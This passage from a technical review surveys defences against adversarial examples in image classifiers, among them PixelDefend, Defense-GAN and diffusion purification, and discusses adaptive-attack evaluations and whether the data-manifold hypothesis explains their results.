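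Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which depends on the distances from an input to its neighbours. They tried to evade it and failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that it misses adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence, even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector. High confidence usually requires a larger perturbation, so these examples should have been easier to catch if the detector measured departure from the manifold. It may instead have learned to detect inputs close to the decision boundary.

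Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested the location claim more directly. They trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and multiplied these predictions to get the probability of a whole image. The model had no information about the classifier or the attacks. To judge an input, they counted the training images that were no more probable than it, T out of N, and computed

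p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

An image less probable than all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gets a p-value of 1/50,001. Unaltered test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if they come from the same distribution as the training images. Adversarial examples had much lower p-values.

But images with random noise also had very low p-values. With changes of up to eight brightness levels, an ordinary network still classified 87 per cent of the noisy images correctly, while the strongest attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise was even easier to detect than some of the most effective attacks, which make smaller changes. So low probability isn't enough to cause an error. Song and colleagues suggest that neural networks share a bias that protects them from random noise. These results are consistent with the location claim, but they leave open why some departures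 from the manifold do so much more harm than others.

### Moving the image back

PixelDefend also purifies images. It replaces each value in an image in turn with the most probable value under the PixelCNN, staying within 16 brightness levels of the input. Under the strongest attack that Song and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, this raised an ordinary network's accuracy from zero to 46 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by seven percentage points. Combined with a simple form of adversarial training, it reached 70 per cent under attack, compared with 32 per cent for the best of the other defences they tested.

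Raising an image's probability doesn't necessarily return it to the manifold, because the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a purifier allowed to change images too much would push them all toward the most probable image, and the classifier would then misclassify most of them.

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed in 2018, is closer to the geometric idea. It uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a short code into an image. Defense-GAN searches for a code whose image resembles the input and gives that image to the classifier, so the classifier only receives images on the surface formed by the generator's possible outputs.

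### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

Many early evaluations used attacks designed for an undefended classifier. Song and colleagues did try to attack PixelDefend and its classifier together, but their attack returned images identical to the originals. They took this as one sign that the combined system was hard to fool, though it could equally mean that the attack wasn't working.

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, using attacks adapted to each defence. Seven of the nine had seemed robust because they made it hard for standard attacks to find useful gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack for the three manifold-based methods and for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

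| Method | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend, ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

Adversarial training remained as robust as its inventors had claimed, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no further benefit. According to Song and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 that an attacker could bypass Feinman and colleagues' detector.

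These results helped make adaptive evaluation the standard of evidence. Researchers design an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to testing a model on data it was not trained on.

One way to check an evaluation is to let the attack change images without limit. It should then fool any classifier every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is defective. Researchers should also count an image as safe only if the network withstands every attack tried on it. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50 per cent under either attack alone but zero under this rule.

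The same standard applies when a defence is used to test a theory. PixelDefend's original results no longer support the cause claim after the adaptive evaluation. They had seemed to support it because moving images toward higher probability appeared to remove most of the errors.

### Is the idea at fault, or the estimate of the manifold?

Kindermans and Staats, in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, argue that the problem with PixelDefend and Defense-GAN is "not conceptual but practical", because learning an accurate manifold is extremely difficult. Their evidence is the Squiggles result. The large errors of Shamir and colleagues' autoencoders also make it plausible that the learned manifolds were too inaccurate.

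If every failed defence can be blamed on a poor estimate of the manifold, the failures don't test the manifold idea unless its proponents say in advance how accurate the estimate has to be, or show that defences improve as estimates do.

The Defense-GAN result counts against the view that these defences need only better estimates of the manifold. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect projector would leave these images unchanged, so in principle the defence fails completely. Its remaining accuracy of 55 per cent comes from errors in its search for the closest generated image, which alter the attacker's image. A more accurate search would therefore have weakened the defence.

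A defender of the manifold idea can still object that the generator's surface isn't the data manifold, since it may include the in-between shapes that Brown and colleagues described. Checking whether people accept the successful examples as ordinary digits would help settle this.

For PixelDefend, one could measure the probability that its generative model assigns to purified images that still fool the classifier. If they are as probable as natural images, the purifier succeeded by its own measure but the errors remained. If they are much less probable, the purifier failed to return them to the distribution, as Kindermans and Staats would expect. Athalye and colleagues report only the accuracy.

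A better test would use a purifier with no estimation error. On Squiggles or FONTS, the program that draws the images could supply the nearest image on the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues' search for the closest undistorted letter came close to this, but the search was given the correct letter and typeface, and the attack wasn't designed to defeat it. A fair test would withhold the label, attack the purifier and classifier together, and then replace the drawing program with learned generators of decreasing quality. If the classifier was fragile even with the true program, estimation error couldn't explain the fragility. If robustness was high with the true program and declined steadily as the generators got worse, Kindermans and Staats' explanation would have good support.

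### Diffusion purification and the role of randomness

Diffusion models were much better generators. Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022, which adds random noise several times larger in norm than the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise is supposed to drown out the perturbation, so that the model restores something close to the clean image.

The DiffPure paper reported 70.64 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but two later evaluations measured about 46 per cent. *ADBM* (2024) describes the original adaptive attack as flawed and argues that the improved attacks after it were still too weak.

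Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether purification brings attacked images back toward the originals. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, purified them with three kinds of diffusion sampling, and measured the L2 distance to the originals before and after purification. With all three kinds, the average distance rose and a measure of visual similarity fell. With the most common kind, the distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths or redirects it.

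A larger distance from the original doesn't necessarily mean that the image is off the manifold, since it could have moved to a different natural image. But the distance does show that diffusion purification is not even approximately a projection to the nearest manifold point. If the originals lie on the manifold, the 2ε argument implies that such a projection would leave images at most about 2.15 from their originals on average, whereas the purified images were 3.64 away.

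Most of the image's movement during purification comes from the purifier's random numbers. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same image repeatedly, the directions it moved in had an average correlation of only 0.22. An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers is therefore attacking a system that changes each time.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, separated this effect from purification itself by giving the attacker the random numbers. They compared a purifier that uses randomness both when adding and when removing noise with one that uses it only when adding noise. When the attacker knew the random numbers for the adding stage, the second purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the first kept a good deal. The first lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the random numbers for both stages.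 If the purifiers worked mainly by washing out the perturbation with noise, disclosing the added noise should have affected both similarly.

The table includes measurements from both teams. The attacks had an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Purifier | Basic attack | Attack that allows for randomness | Attacker knows the random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 (Liu and colleagues) | 69.0% | 56.0%, or 48.9% with a longer attack | – |
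| Diffusion purifier, CIFAR-10 (Yuezhang and Wei) | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| Diffusion purifier, ImageNet (Yuezhang and Wei) | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The middle column is the better guide to security, because a defender can usually keep the random numbers secret. Purification is still behind adversarial training by that measure, since the adversarially trained network that Salvatore and colleagues examined in 2026 had 71.07 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the attacks weren't identical. For testing the manifold accounts, the last column matters more, because secret random numbers can hide a classifier's weaknesses whatever the shape of the data.

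Yuezhang and Wei explain the effect of randomness with a simple geometric model that doesn't require a thin data manifold. In this model, the harmful perturbations around an image form a cap centred on the most harmful direction. Their attack that accounted for randomness had an average correlation of 0.17 with that direction, so only about 17 per cent of the perturbation's length was useful.

Yuezhang and Wei tested the model on an undefended CIFAR-10 network by gradually turning perturbations from random directions toward an adversarial one. They used 1,000 images and 100 random directions for each. Accuracy stayed high at first, then typically fell from 75 to 25 per cent over about a ninth of the turn. They conclude that adversarial regions are fairly large and continuous, rather than the tiny scattered pockets Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. Their test followed only paths toward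 a known adversarial direction, so it can't exclude small pockets elsewhere.

### The protection that remains

Even when the attacker knows the random numbers, purification gives some protection. Yuezhang and Wei attribute it to compression. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier f is an ordinary function, and its compression rate for a perturbation η is

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

For the CIFAR-10 purifier in the table, the average rate for random perturbations was 0.231, so an attack with a limit of 8/255 should affect the classifier about as much as an attack of less than 2/255 would without the purifier. Yuezhang and Wei used the classifier's own sensitivity to small attacks to predict a robust accuracy of 26.0 per cent, close to the measured 23.7 per cent. For the other two kinds of sampling, they predicted 40.9 per cent and measured 34.9 per cent in one case, and predicted 10.6 per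 cent and measured 10.9 per cent in the other.

They argue that the compression acts mainly off the manifold. If the data have a normal distribution, one small step of size h along the score multiplies a perturbation in a direction with variance σ² by

1 − h/σ²

After one step with h = 0.005, a perturbation along a direction with variance 1 keeps 99.5 per cent of its length, while one along a direction with variance 0.01 keeps half. After five steps, they keep 97.5 and 3 per cent. The purifier removes changes that natural images rarely show and keeps the common ones. Measurements on real diffusion models followed the same broad pattern but did not match the exact predictions for normal data.

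Of all the evidence, this best fits the manifold accounts, but it doesn't show that adversarial perturbations favour off-manifold directions. Almost all directions are off-manifold, so compressing the off-manifold ones weakens almost any attack. For example, a purifier might leave 20 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions alone and compress the rest to 23.1 per cent of their original size. Even if the classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, the largest effect of a small perturbation would then fall to about 24 per cent of its former size. The random-subspace baseline therefore explains the benefit of compression as well as a preference for off-manifold directions does.

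Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that a better model of the images makes a better defence, as Kindermans and Staats would predict. Replacing one diffusion model with a larger one of the same kind raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.3 to 56.0 per cent under the same attack. But neither figure separates the effect of purification from that of randomness.

In another experiment, however, they continued training the smaller diffusion model on perturbations chosen to mislead a classifier, which raised robust accuracy from 47.3 to 51.5 per cent. Perturbations chosen using a measure of pixel error gave no improvement (47.0 per cent). The successful training also made the model worse at generating natural images, raising its FID score from 3.2 to 5.2. The gain therefore seems to have come from information about the classifier's weaknesses, as in adversarial training, rather than from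 a more accurate model of the data manifold.
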